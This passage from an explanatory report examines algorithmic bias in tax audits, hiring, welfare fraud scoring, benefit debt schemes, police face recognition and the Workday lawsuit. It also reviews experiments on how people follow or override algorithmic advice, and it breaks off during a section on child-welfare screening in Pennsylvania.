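The head of the IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report from the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), states that the IRS had cut new EITC audits from 183,607 to 86,521 in a year and introduced a new scoring model. At the time of the report, the IRS was also preparing to test a machine-learning model for finding ineligible claims and had begun testing another to detect false business expenses.

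Reducing the number of audits does not necessarily make selection more equal. If the IRS halved the 2014 audit rates for everyone, it would audit 1.5% of Black claimants and 0.52% of other claimants, the same ratio as before. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. As of May 2025, the IRS had no results to report from the new model or the tests.

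In September 2024, an advisory subcommittee had similarly called the changes promising but could not tell whether they would work (Treasury Department, *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee*, 2024). It also wrote that outside pressure to crack down on overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set up the algorithms. The software's objective was partly a political choice, and making the model more accurate would not have changed that objective.

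### Five years of hiring in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. An analyst at the agency turns each vacancy an employer submits into keywords and filters. TalentClue, a commercial platform, returns matching profiles, and the analyst shortlists candidates from these for the employer. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited this process using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from between September 2017 and September 2022.

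Men and women were hired at similar rates overall, though the shortlists were less equal. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 93% of men's.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
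| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were therefore less likely to be shortlisted for full-time and better-paid jobs. The ratios for full-time and middle-salary jobs are just below the four-fifths benchmark that American agencies use.

Some disparities arise from who is in the candidate pool. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the data included none of them. Their complete absence is suspicious, and Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that someone may have truncated the age range when preparing the data. Women were slightly over-represented among registered candidates, so an overall shortage of female applicants cannot explain the shortlists.

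Searches on TalentClue matched women to vacancies with an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than for men's matches, and women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. This difference arose before the shortlist, but it could come from the keywords, the ranking or the candidates' own experience. The platform's contribution is mostly unknown because the vendor did not disclose how it ranks profiles. Analysts can also filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, which keywords they chose or whom the searches left out.

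In property and architecture, women were 27% of the matched candidates and 15% of those shortlisted. The analysts chose the shortlist by hand, so the platform is a less likely cause of the gap. The data lacked candidates' skills, qualifications and work experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women. Education may explain part of the gap across the agency. Candidates with degrees reached the shortlist about 40% less often than those who had only finished secondary school, and most of the candidates with degrees were women.

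The agency did not systematically collect data on employers' decisions after the shortlist. This weakens both the evidence of unequal treatment by employers and the reassuring figure for hires. An auditor would need records from every stage, because small gaps can compound. If women's chance of passing each of three stages is 90% of men's, every stage meets the four-fifths benchmark, but women's overall chance is only 73% of men's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

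The results for smaller groups are less reliable. Non-binary candidates appeared in only 285 pairings and reached the shortlist in 3.5% of them, or about ten, compared with 11.9% for men. The audit lists the size of the group from outside the EU as 242 and reports that 0.077% of that group went forward to employers. One person out of 242 would be 0.4%, so the two figures must be based on different counts. For the larger groups, the reported probabilities of a chance result are probably too low, because the tests treated each pairing as independent even though one person can appear in many pairings.

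The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9% of pairings. If women's rate had stayed the same fraction of men's, this decline alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. The gap fell further than that, so women's chances improved relative to men's, although the reason is not clear from the records.

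### Austria's jobseeker model

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model that made the role of sex much easier to see. It sorted unemployed people into three groups by their estimated chance of finding work. Galdón-Clavell notes that its inputs included gender and caring duties. In a version of the formula that became public, being a woman lowered the logarithm of the odds of finding work by 0.14. Caring duties, which counted only for women, lowered it by another 0.15. The combined effect multiplies the odds by

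e^(−0.14 − 0.15) = 0.75

A mother with caring duties therefore had estimated odds of finding work that were three-quarters those of an otherwise identical man. If his estimated chance were 50%, hers would be 43%.

The AMS could argue that these numbers reflected a labour market in which women find work less often than men. Critics replied that the agency would be using discrimination by past employers to decide how much support to offer. Both can be right, because a forecast can be accurate and still be a poor basis for rationing help. A low score would help a woman if it brought her more training, but the AMS planned to move people with the poorest prospects out of its more expensive programmes.

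Nobody can tell whether analysts in Barcelona filtered candidates by sex. The sex penalty in the Austrian formula was public, so people could dispute it, but the formula does not show how caseworkers would have used it. Researchers have also studied profiling with records from Germany's employment service, according to Galdón-Clavell, but Germany did not deploy those models.

### Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Britain

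Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model that Rotterdam had used to rank about 30,000 people on benefits by their risk of breaking the rules. Researchers almost never get this kind of access from a welfare agency. The city stopped using the model in 2021, and the journalists published their analysis in 2023, after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made fraud detection a national issue. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' impressions. It tended to give higher risk scores to women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch.

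With the model file, the journalists could change one fact about an invented person and see how the score moved. This is strong evidence about what the model did. It cannot show whether people with higher scores really broke the rules more often, for which one needs reliable outcomes. The training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, so the model had no outcomes for people whom the city had never investigated. Random investigations could have filled that gap, as random audits did in the tax study. (Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for a similar purpose.)

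Outsiders do not have access to the British model for scoring benefit advances, so they depend on the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) own analyses. An internal analysis from February 2024, which campaigners obtained through a freedom-of-information request, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The assessment that DWP published in December 2025, described in the first section, had results only for age and nationality. It found disparities by both, and DWP kept the model in use.

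DWP's main reassurance about nationality is that officials refused claims from referred UK and non-UK nationals at similar rates. This comparison covers only people the model had flagged. It also assumes that the refusals were correct, so if officials were too suspicious of foreign claimants, their refusals would make the model look better than it was.

The random control group could provide a better test. Officials review these requests whatever the model's score, so DWP could count how many honest claimants in each group the model would have flagged. The estimates for small groups would be very uncertain. If the control group included 190 honest claimants from one age group and the model would have flagged 10% of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. DWP could narrow this range by pooling several years of control cases, if the model had not changed much over those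 years. To test for differences by race and disability, it would first have to persuade more claimants to answer questions about them.

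## Inquiries, court cases and wrongful arrests

Inquiries and court cases show how individual decisions based on a computer's output harmed people, while the records in the previous section show how groups fared on average. In the Netherlands, the tax office used nationality to score childcare benefit claims and drove thousands of families into debt, often over small mistakes. Australia and South Africa wronged benefit claimants by using fixed rules rather than models trained on data. American police have arrested more than a dozen people after false facial recognition matches. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case about hiring software, a judge allowed discrimination claims to proceed in 2024 and 2025 without deciding whether they were true.

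Documented cases can show how a failure happened and which safeguard did not work, but not how often failures happen. A dozen known wrongful arrests could come from ten thousand searches or ten million, and lawyers and journalists may have missed many others.

A case also rarely proves that bias caused a particular error, even if the system is known to be biased. Suppose a system wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000 innocent people in group A and 6 in every 1,000 in group B. At group A's rate, it would have flagged two of those six people in group B anyway. The disparity accounts for the other four, or

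(6 − 2) / 6 = 67%

of the wrongful flags in group B, but nobody can say which four. If group B's rate were 3 in 1,000, the share would be only 33%, and any one person in the group would probably have been flagged without the disparity.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays much of parents' childcare costs in advance, and the tax office later checks whether they qualified. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no explanation of the score. This made it hard for the official to dismiss the suspicion that a high score raised.

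The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated and in 2020 called the use of this information unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office argued that nationality was relevant because foreign applicants qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. The regulator answered that the office could have checked their residence status instead.

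It also found that officials had used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. In one case, they had suspicions about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals and so requested details of all 6,000 or so Ghanaian applicants. The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021.

The worst harm came after selection. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state advanced €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents had proof of paying only €1,500 of their share, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back. It interpreted the law as entitling parents to either the full allowance or none, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this until October 2019. The office also recorded many parents as acting with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

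A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, the members of parliament who had passed the law and the judges who had upheld its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021, and in 2022 it acknowledged institutional racism in the tax office.

It is difficult to say how much of this harm the model caused, because officials had also targeted whole childminding agencies without it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families who used one agency and whose benefits a fraud team had stopped as a group. An unbiased model would have selected a different mix of families, but they would have faced the same harsh procedure. Unequal selection helps explain why families of foreign origin suffered more, but a small error could cost a family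 its savings because of the repayment rule.

A 2022 study by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears discrimination complaints, found that the tax office had checked parents of foreign origin more often than others. To deal with the uncertainty about individual cases, the institute treated this finding as grounds for presuming discrimination when such a parent complained. The tax office then had to show that it had acted for some other reason. In *McCleskey*, the American death-penalty case described earlier, the defendant had to prove that race had affected his own sentence, and he lost.

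The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised around 40,000 of them, many after years of waiting.

Some claims about other harms are less certain than the debts. Child protection authorities removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, a figure that caused outrage. Statistics Netherlands then compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had raised the rate of such measures. The comparison used average rates, so it cannot rule out that debt led to some parents losing their children, though the total alone is not evidence of this.

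### The judgment on SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate Dutch system for finding benefit and tax fraud. A group of agencies, such as a city and the tax office, could ask the social affairs ministry to run it on a neighbourhood. The system combined up to 17 categories of records, including work, debts, housing and education. It replaced names with codes, compared the records with a risk model and restored the names of people who matched. The ministry passed those names to the agencies for investigation.

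Civil-rights groups sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled against the state in February 2020. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate reason to link data. But the state had refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing, as Britain's DWP does, that fraudsters could adapt to them. The judges held that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it was too opaque to justify such an intrusion into private life.

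The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, though people often cite the case as proof that it did. It noted that the state had used the system only in so-called problem districts, and that this could reinforce prejudice against poor people and migrants. It could not tell whether the state had controlled that risk, because it could not see how the model worked. The state had kept the model secret to protect it from fraudsters, and this secrecy also left the state unable to defend it. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

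### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic simple enough to check by hand, and involved neither training data nor nationality. Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office has employers' figures for the whole year. From 2015, the welfare department compared the two. Where it had no payslips, it divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

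A person who spends half the year on benefits with no earnings and the other half in a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight earns A$26,000 that year.

| | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings assumed by the scheme | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the department would calculate under the scheme that it had overpaid this person by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and demand A$5,850 that she did not owe. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but not for casual workers, students and anyone who has found or lost a job. The scheme therefore systematically disadvantaged some groups, even though none of its rules were learned from data.

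The department had previously asked employers for payslips when records did not match. Under Robodebt, it instead wrote to recipients asking for proof of earnings from several years before. If they did not answer or could not find their payslips, the department used the average. Removing the human inquiry made the scheme cheap enough to expand from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

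Australia's Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging income was invalid, and it later agreed to repay or cancel the debts. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice as early as 2014 that averaging might be unlawful without a change in legislation. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

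### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's welfare agency made a similar mistake when deciding who should get a grant in the first place. In May 2020 it launched the Social Relief of Distress grant for people with no income and no other grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes the scheme. The grant pays R370 a month (about US$23), almost 50% below the food poverty line. Regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications. The agency checked applicants automatically against government databases and their bank accounts, and in many cases treated the result as final.

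One income test checked whether money had arrived in the applicant's account, so a loan from a friend or money received on behalf of someone else would count as income. A caseworker could have cleared up such a deposit with one question. Applicants also had to appeal online, even if they had struggled with the first online form.

According to Wits University, the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. This fall does not measure wrongful refusals, because the 2022 regulations also changed the income limit and some former recipients may have found work. Working out the error rate would require investigating a random sample of refused applicants.

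The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the process in court in 2023. In January 2025, the High Court agreed that it unfairly excluded people who were legally entitled to help. The court struck down the rules on automated bank and database checks, and found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026, so the ruling was not yet final.

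More representative training data would not have fixed either scheme, because neither used a trained model. Both agencies used an easily obtained figure, an annual average or a bank deposit, as a proxy for income in a particular period, and left it to poor people to prove that the computer's result was wrong.

### Three arrests after a face match

British and American police say that a face match is only a lead, but three American cases show how a match can result in an arrest.

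In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. The state police had run a poor-quality frame from the shop's camera through face-recognition software. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2024 that the search produced 243 photographs, with an old driving licence photo of Williams in ninth place, and that the examiner chose his as the best match. Detectives put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. She picked Williams. The police held him for about 30 hours.

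The line-up added little to the evidence from the face match, because a face search returns the people a witness is most likely to confuse with the offender. Suppose police run 100 searches. The software finds the offender in the 30 searches where he is in the database, and returns an innocent person who looks like him in the other 70. If witnesses pick out the real offender 80% of the time and a close lookalike 50% of the time, they will identify 24 guilty people and 35 innocent ones. If the innocent suspects had not resembled the offender, witnesses might have picked only 10% of them, or seven people. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

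An alibi depends less on appearance than a line-up does, but only if the police check it. In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police accused a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, he told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they rejected this mainly because of a face match. Dillon was later cleared, and he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in June 2026. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating candidates from a search as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of investigating independently.

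The third case began with a fake identity card that a woman used in a series of bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case and ran the card's photo through their own face recognition software, as Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News. The software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Even a correct match would only have identified the person pictured on the card, who might not have been the woman using it.

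Surveillance cameras had filmed the woman in the banks. Lipps has since filed a complaint, described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The complaint alleges that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage, and that a Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, requested an arrest warrant without investigating properly. FindLaw reports that, according to the police chief, county prosecutors filed for the warrant and a judge agreed there was probable cause.

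Police arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She got out of jail on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She says she had never been to North Dakota before her arrest, and that she lost her home and car while in custody.

North Dakota would have had no reason to seek her transfer without the face match, but the match explains only part of her detention. According to the complaint, Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. She also contested her transfer to North Dakota, according to FindLaw. A court there then set a bond of $100,000, which she could not pay.

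Fargo's police first defended their safeguards, but in March 2026 their chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* describes one of them: the department had said that its detectives used a state intelligence centre's tool, when the images had come from West Fargo. Police had since submitted the surveillance photos, which brought other people to their attention. Detectives could have submitted them before asking for a warrant.

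Zibolski told reporters that he had found no malice, and suggested "a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight", according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). The department then restricted the software to its criminal investigators and required a commander to approve each case first. It also stopped them from using other police departments' systems, Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reported. The department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), adds a monthly review of searches and case outcomes. If every department kept such records, researchers could start to calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

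*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Lipps sued the city and Heck in September on five counts, including malicious prosecution, and is asking for $10 million. The complaint does not accuse Heck of using the software himself. Zibolski's admission confirms that the investigation went wrong, but a court would still have to decide whether anyone broke the law. Lipps's lawyer complains that the authorities dropped the charges without stating that she was innocent.

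### The racial pattern in the known arrests

CBS News put the American total at "over a dozen" in June 2026. Hill had reported in August 2023 that all six people then known to have been wrongly accused after a face match were Black.

One would expect this if the software returned more false matches for Black people, as it did in many laboratory tests, but also if police mostly searched for Black suspects. If errors were equally common for everyone and half of the people searched for were Black, all six victims would be Black by chance less than 2% of the time. If 90% were Black, it would happen 53% of the time. Software with equal error rates for everyone would still have produced mostly Black victims in Detroit, where three of the six cases occurred. Police figures from the first half of 2020 showed that 68 of 70 searches there concerned Black people.

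The six cases therefore cannot show why Black residents bore nearly all of the known harm. The cause could be biased software, biased searching, or a real difference in who was suspected of the crimes. Dividing the responsibility between the software and the police would require records of every search, including those that caused no harm.

Some critics want to ban police use of face recognition even if it becomes accurate. Guariglia (2025) takes this view in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and argues that the police cannot be trusted with the technology. The arrests support the narrower claim that some officers skipped basic checks. A case for a total ban would also require comparing those harms with the crimes that police solved using the software.

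### The British inspectors' findings

British ministers and police chiefs have relied on human checks as their main protection against wrong matches. In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on how well those checks worked in retrospective searches. It covered police forces and the National Crime Agency.

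Bot Mutiny quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence" and needed further inquiries before officers acted on them. Others knew this but did not always look for enough supporting evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors warned that police could arrest the wrong people as a result. (Researchers have tested how readily people defer to a machine's answer in experiments.)

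These findings concern the human check, which the laboratory tests did not cover. The algorithm is still more likely to put an innocent person from an ethnic minority on the candidate list, and nothing reliably protects that person once they are on it.

The inspectorate's "small number of cases" does not give an error rate. Roughly 216,000 searches returned at least one candidate in the year to March 2026. If officers acted wrongly on one in a thousand of those, there would be about 216 cases a year, though the real number could be much higher or lower. CaraComp reports that police did not always log their use of the software, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why, and later reviewers would have trouble finding the case.

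Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, read the report more favourably and was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities". Pete Fussey, the former police adviser, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, and that investigators who took the computer's suggestion at face value had not provided it.

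The inspectors also complained that no comprehensive law governs the technology, which leaves forces unsure when they may use it. A week earlier, the Home Office had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked what powers and resources the watchdog would have.

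### *Mobley v. Workday*

Unlike a person who is wrongly arrested, a rejected job applicant may not know that anything went wrong, because the rejection is usually a short email that gives no reason. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

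Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected this as a reason to dismiss the whole case, because Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the rejection of candidates to it, as Mobley alleged. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact, which do not require intent. At this stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so she decided only whether Workday could be sued and made no finding about what its software had done.

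In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. She found that they had enough in common to bring the claim together at this early stage because they all challenged the same recommendation system. Workday had told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. The number of people rejected is smaller, since one person can send hundreds of applications, and an algorithm did not necessarily make each decision, since employers use the software in different ways. In July 2025 the judge extended the group to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a screening product that Workday had bought. She did not find in either order that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

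Mobley's run of rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each application had a 2% chance of success and the results were independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13%

If each application had a 5% chance of success, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be 0.6%, assuming the results were independent. They may not be if one company's software screens every application. An applicant whom the software underrates for one job may get the same low rating everywhere, whereas 100 separate recruiters would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. This is the most worrying possibility in the case, and it could happen even without a bias against older people. The rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read that application, but a simple rule, such as a required licence, could reject someone just as quickly as a biased model.

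To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how often the tools recommended older and younger applicants for similar jobs. They would also have to separate the software's recommendations from each employer's filters and recruiters' choices. Workday and its customers hold the records needed for this, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways for outsiders to get them.

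## How people decide when an algorithm advises them

Workday and the British police answer critics of their software by saying that a person makes the final decision. That protects people only if the decision-maker rejects bad advice more readily than good. In experiments, recruiters, bankers and members of the public mostly failed to do this. American judges have often departed from risk scores, usually without improving on them. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania, however, caught some wrong scores. People who decide without an algorithm can also be biased and inconsistent, so a fair test has to compare all the alternatives.

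### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias leads people to accept an algorithm's wrong advice, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and military cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a rate measured in one job may not hold in another.

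People can also use the same advice differently for different groups. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or face a new arrest if a judge released them before trial. Each participant read 25 profiles of real defendants, which stated their race, and earned more for accurate estimates. A randomly chosen group also saw a score from a model that used age, type of offence and criminal history but not race. For each defendant, the researchers calculated the score's influence:

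influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

If people estimate 40% without the score, the score is 60%, and people who see it estimate 50%, the score's influence is 10/20, or 0.5. When the score raised estimates, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants. A score that raised the estimate for a white defendant by 4 percentage points would therefore raise it by about 5 for a Black defendant. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the score when the defendant was Black.

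Participants who saw the score were still less accurate than the score alone, and the more confident ones tended to do worse. The experiment shows how a well-calibrated score can produce unequal estimates. However, half of the participants finished the whole task within 12 minutes, and they were not judges, who may behave differently.

### Choosing between equally good applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), gave 528 Americans four minutes to pick three of five applicants for a job. Two of the applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and anyone who rejected that applicant had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves and based the moderate level of bias on how real language models had ranked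 such résumés.

| Recommendations shown | Choices favouring white applicants, high-status jobs | Choices favouring white applicants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One applicant from each group | 49% | 54% |
| White applicants about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| White applicants about one-quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

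Participants showed no significant racial preference when they received no advice or balanced advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices closely matched it and did not differ significantly from it.

A low opinion of the advice did little to protect participants from its bias. For high-status jobs, participants who thought the recommendations were poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants when the software recommended only non-white applicants. Among participants who called the advice unimportant, extreme bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by 4 points on average, while extreme bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. People may be better at noticing the kinds of discrimination they already know about.

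Because the applicants were equally good, following the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment does not show that participants would have passed over a clearly better applicant on the software's advice. But employers often have several applicants of similar quality, and if the software breaks every tie in favour of the same group, the result is discrimination. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the process are not enough, and its evidence supports that for close decisions like these.

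### Overseers with preferences of their own

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

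A third of the professionals received no advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the two models equally often. Without advice, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic model reversed the preference for women, putting them at a disadvantage.

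Nobody followed either model closely. When a model graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. A model can therefore change which group loses out even if people often ignore it, because it pushes every decision in the same direction while individual disagreements partly cancel out.

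The professionals' stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with advice as without it, even when the advice came from a fair model. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that prejudiced people might use a fair model's advice as a baseline and adjust it more precisely to their own preferences, but they found no sign of this.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants judged a teacher after seeing a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more often when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

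When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, the pattern disappeared. They suggest that recent news of the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, though the result could also reflect a difference between civil servants and other people. Either way, the experiments are weaker evidence about officials than people often assume.

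### Judges in Kentucky and Wisconsin

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Green and Chen's summary of a study by Megan Stevenson, the score recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its old level. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities.

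According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Alex Albright also studied Kentucky and found that judges' decisions with the score were more racially unequal than both their earlier decisions and the score's recommendations. Judges overrode a recommendation of release more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Judges in whiter counties also changed their habits more.

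The second of these causes can widen a statewide gap even if every judge treats the two races identically. Suppose a state has two counties with 1,000 defendants each, and both release 30% of defendants of each race. The first county has 900 white defendants and 100 Black defendants, and the second has 100 white defendants and 900 Black defendants. If only the first county raises its rate to 40%, the statewide rate becomes 39% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Stevenson adjusted for such regional trends, which helps explain why she and Albright disagree.

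Other things in Kentucky changed along with the law, so before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the court randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score. In 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It also had little effect on racial differences. Weak evidence suggests that it made decisions harsher for risky men and more lenient for women. The trial is good evidence that a score can change very little, but it took place in a single court.

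### Why overriding often fails

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from earlier research that American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, "but typically in detrimental ways". A 2023 study of individual bail judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

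Simple arithmetic makes this result less surprising. Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who overrides half of the wrong recommendations and only a tenth of the right ones might seem perceptive. But she corrects 50 errors and introduces 90 new ones. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, review improves accuracy only when

(share of wrong recommendations overridden) / (share of right ones overridden) > (1 − e)/e

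To improve on the accuracy of a tool that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer has to override its wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate of its right ones. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, that ratio only has to exceed 1.5. Human review therefore adds the most accuracy when the algorithm is poor.

The arithmetic holds only if everyone agrees on which recommendations are right. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia tended to be lenient with young offenders despite their high risk scores. This leniency is an error if the only aim is to prevent crime, but a judge who thinks young people are less to blame for their actions would not consider it one.

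### Child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania

Staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a model has given each report a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did.

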